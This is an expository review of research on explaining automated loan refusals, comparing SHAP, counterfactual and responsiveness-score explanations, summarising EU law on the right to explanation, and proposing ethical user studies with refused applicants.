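State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether SHAP and other explanations would let a bank customer exercise her rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They contacted about 30 experts, received nine usable questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each. Most participants were academics.

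The experts considered a bank that used a random forest, trained on German credit data, to refuse risky applicants. Each expert saw a SHAP chart for the whole model and two of three explanations of an individual refusal. The three explanations were a SHAP chart, a pair of altered applications that the model would have approved (from the DiCE method), and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome (from the LORE method). The experts assessed the explanations for one customer the model had correctly classified as high-risk and one it had misclassified.

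Eight of the nine experts saw the SHAP chart for an individual refusal. In written answers, they described it as partially suitable for contesting the decision. One reason was that customers would "know where to further inquire". In the multiple-choice answers, as many agreed as disagreed that the chart would let a customer contest the decision effectively. Most thought it inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair, and several found it confusing.

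DiCE did slightly better. A small majority of the six experts who saw it thought it suitable for contesting a decision, and one noted that it would let customers check whether the bank had entered their data correctly. But it also seemed inadequate for checking lawfulness. In the interviews, some experts wanted a justification for the decision as well as an account of how the model had reached it. SHAP can't supply a justification, because an attribution of −0.25 to savings doesn't show that the bank was entitled to count savings that heavily.

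The experts' assessments hardly differed between the correct refusal and the mistaken one. But they were judging whether the explanations were suitable, not looking for the mistake, so this doesn't show that customers would miss it. A test with a planted error would show whether customers notice it.

The study is useful evidence about what lawyers would expect, but no bank customers took part. State and colleagues asked the experts to answer as the bank's own legal consultant, which would put them on the opposite side from the customer in a dispute, and told them to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is simplistic and that some of their questions were leading.

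### Can the highlighted features change the decision?

US lenders have to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Lenders often do this by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024). An applicant may take the list as advice. Cheon and colleagues tested whether changing any one of the listed features could have led to approval.

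Their alternative, the responsiveness score, is the share of possible changes to a feature that would reverse the refusal:

$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x') \ge t\bigr), \qquad x' \text{ drawn evenly from } R_j(x)$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $t$ is the approval threshold, and $R_j(x)$ contains every application the person could reach by changing feature $j$. The set excludes impossible changes, such as getting younger, and includes side effects, so a longer account history also makes the applicant older.

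In one example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. She could reduce her loans to two, one or none. The model would approve her with two or none but, oddly, not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always get her approved, so it scores 1. She cannot change her age, so it scores 0.

Cheon and colleagues compared the methods on three credit datasets. Each explanation listed up to four features, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recommends. The table shows the results for logistic regression, as percentages of all refused applicants. The last two columns show how often SHAP listed at least one feature that could have reversed the refusal on its own.

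| Dataset | One change could reverse the refusal | SHAP listed such a feature | SHAP did so when limited to changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the home equity data, 77.3% of SHAP's explanations contained no feature that could have helped by itself, compared with 92.7% of LIME's. These figures understate how useful SHAP was, because no list could have helped the 59% of applicants for whom a single change was never enough. Among the other 41%, SHAP listed a useful feature for 55%. The equivalent figure is 73% for Give Me Some Credit and zero for German credit. Leaving out features that nobody can change, such as age, raises the figures to 72% for home equity, 92% for Give Me Some Credit and 47% for German credit. Much of the problem on the German data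 therefore comes from listing features the applicant can't change, which a lender could easily fix.

Explanations based on responsiveness scores contained only useful features by design, because they leave out every feature that scores zero. The score also weights all possible changes equally, so a raise of $200 a month counts as much as one of $20,000, although few applicants could get the second. And the test covers only one change at a time, so SHAP gets no credit for listing two features that would work if changed together.

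Listing a feature that could help an applicant can still mislead them if the list leaves out how the feature must change. Cheon and colleagues studied this using a more complex model trained on Give Me Some Credit. One applicant earned $4,100 a month and could have got the loan only by earning at least $581 less. Another was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her if she had paid off enough debt to reach 66%, but not if she had paid off more and reached 55%. Fewer than 7% of the explanations from SHAP and LIME included even one feature that could change the decision by itself, would keep doing so beyond some threshold, and had to change in the direction people would expect.

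These tests had no human participants. They show that a sensible reader could follow a SHAP list and fail, but they don't measure how often real applicants treat such a list as advice. In interviews by Xuan and colleagues, three of nine people used a SHAP chart to recommend changes.

### What people do with counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the obvious alternative to SHAP for this task because it identifies a change that would reverse the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) compares the two kinds of explanation for four refused loans. SHAP ranked loan size as the most important feature in all four cases, but didn't show how much less the applicants would have to ask for to be approved.

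*From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that people generally see counterfactuals as more actionable than feature importance, especially after an unfavorable decision. But a counterfactual that doesn't fit the person's needs may be worse than a list of features.

People differ in which changes they can make. In the study reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), participants saw 20 refused loan applications, each with two alternative sets of changes. They disagreed about which features were hard to change, and they accepted a recommendation only if the changes stayed below certain limits. Saving another $4,000 may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. A study could therefore first ask participants what they could change and by how much, then show them the explanation and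 count a recommendation as successful only if it stays within those limits.

Many studies only ask people for their opinions of explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals on qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Such ratings can't show whether someone would then choose a change that works.

*Show Me How* (2025) comes closer. Its 34 participants, none of them experts, used counterfactuals with the help of a chatbot. Of these, 82% could justify a decision, 94% could say how to get a different result, and 88% could say what would happen after a given change. People who already knew something about the subject did significantly better than novices, which matters for lending because many applicants know little about credit scoring. The study doesn't show whether the same people would have done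 better or worse with a SHAP chart.

A direct comparison would give each participant one invented refusal with a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, a list based on responsiveness scores, or no explanation. Participants would then choose what to change in the application, and the researcher would run the model on the changed version. This test favors the counterfactual because its recommended changes reverse the refusal by definition. Cases where other details also change before the applicant reapplies are more informative. For example, she may get a year older while she saves. The study should therefore also run the model on the application as it would look when she reapplied.

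### When the provider chooses the explanation

Even a good result might not hold when a bank picks explanations that serve its own interests. Bordt and colleagues point out that the bank could choose the explainer, the explainer's settings, the model, and the reference data (for SHAP, the background distribution). All of these choices can be defensible, so an outsider would struggle to show that the bank made them in bad faith.

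Their experiments show how much this lets explanations vary. With a common type of model trained on German credit data, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. In a simple artificial example with two groups of people, changing the background data from one group to both groups moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

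Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are trivial or even harmful when interests conflict. This seems too strong for an applicant who wants to change the decision. If the bank picks one of 100 true counterfactuals, she still learns of a change that works, although perhaps not the easiest one. The argument is much stronger for an applicant who wants to contest the decision. A bank that had relied on her postcode could truthfully tell her that more savings would have changed the outcome, and she might never ask about the postcode.

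A study can measure how much this freedom matters. For each invented refusal, the researcher generates all the explanations that the bank's stated policy would allow. One person, paid to keep complaints low, chooses an explanation for the bank, and another chooses one for the applicant. Participants then see one of the two and look for grounds to object. If they find far fewer planted errors with the explanations chosen for the bank, the policy gives the bank too much freedom. Regulators could then specify the explainer and the background data in advance.

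The study could also let some participants change the inputs and see how the model responds. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can do this should ignore the bank's explanations, because she can test the model for discrimination directly. But an applicant has no data on other people and may not know which of 20 features to change first, so an explanation could still help her choose. Comparing participants who can only test the model with participants who also get an explanation would show whether explanations help.

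### What EU law asks for

When Bordt and colleagues wrote, it was unclear how much explanation the GDPR required. Its articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The phrase "right to an explanation" comes from debates about a recital, which guides interpretation of the regulation but isn't binding in the same way as the articles.

The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved.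 She asked another court to enforce that decision, and that court asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

The Court ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. The explanation must be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", according to the passage quoted by the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen. It must also let the person understand which of her personal data the agency used, according to a summary by the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator. The words "actually applied" rule out an invented explanation, but they don't obviously stop a company from choosing the most convenient of several accurate explanations.

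Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most credit scoring systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

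Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment passed that year postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is not one of those articles, so its original date appears to stand, but a lender should check the amended text before relying on this.

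Günther and colleagues argue that their explanation cards could help companies comply, though no court or regulator has endorsed the cards. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output. A card could do part of this by stating which conclusions an explanation supports. Article 86 places the duty to the affected person on the organization that uses the system, such as the bank, which could build its own explanation from the provider's card.

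Neither the ruling nor Article 86 requires anyone to test an explanation with users. But whether an explanation is intelligible depends on its readers. A bank that tested its letter on people like its applicants would have much better evidence that applicants can understand it than a bank that only asked its lawyers. A requirement to test could come from the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing for the AI Act. Companies that follow the officially published standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover.

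### Inviting refused applicants into a study

Most studies of refused loans use invented cases, which is the safest approach. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) asked 400 people in France to react to a hypothetical refusal and gave each of four groups a different type of explanation. Nobody's credit was at risk, and the researchers could decide what the file contained. The planted-error test needs this control because putting a mistake into a real application could lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

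The drawback is that participants don't have to live with the result. They can resolve to save $10,000 without giving anything up, and they don't know the invented applicant's circumstances as well as she would. They may also be quite unlike refused applicants. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) studied counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single one, with 236 participants recruited online, almost all of whom had a university degree. A reasonable compromise is to recruit people a lender has refused in the past year and give them an invented file that resembles their own.

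Recruitment should also include people with disabilities. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 user evaluations of explanations and found only one that reported including anyone with a visual impairment. SHAP appeared in 33 of the evaluations, usually as a chart. A blind applicant needs the same information in a form a screen reader can handle, and a study without blind participants can't show that the bank's explanation works for her.

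Studies of real refusals can measure outcomes that studies of invented refusals can't, such as whether people reapply and succeed, but they need stronger safeguards. Applicants may fear that declining to take part will count against them, so an outside researcher should recruit them and not tell the bank who took part. The comparison group should still get whatever explanation the law requires, and the study should not delay anyone in using their right to object.

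Payment raises a similar problem. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* reports paying £1.50 to everyone who completed the study. A flat fee is fair but gives people little reason to think hard, so researchers using invented cases could add a small bonus for each correct answer. With real applicants, a bonus for getting the loan would be unfair to those the model would never approve. Their fee should be modest, because someone just refused credit may find a large one hard to turn down.

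The most serious risk is that an explanation gives applicants false hope. On the home equity data, Cheon and colleagues found that 22% of the applicants refused by the logistic regression, and 53% of those refused by a more complex model, could not have gained approval through any change they were able to make. SHAP still listed features for them, including some that looked changeable, so an applicant might spend a year paying off a credit card and still be refused.

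Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations in such cases and alerting developers or regulators. This would prevent the false hope, but it would also leave the applicant without the information she needs to object. In one of their examples, a model refuses everybody aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. Advice about saving would not help a 62-year-old applicant, but she has good reason to want to know about that rule. It would be better to tell her that nothing she could change would alter the result, and why.

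For everyone else, the researcher should run the model on each recommended change before a real applicant sees it. The bank should then either promise to honor the recommendation for a stated period or warn her that the model may change before she reapplies.
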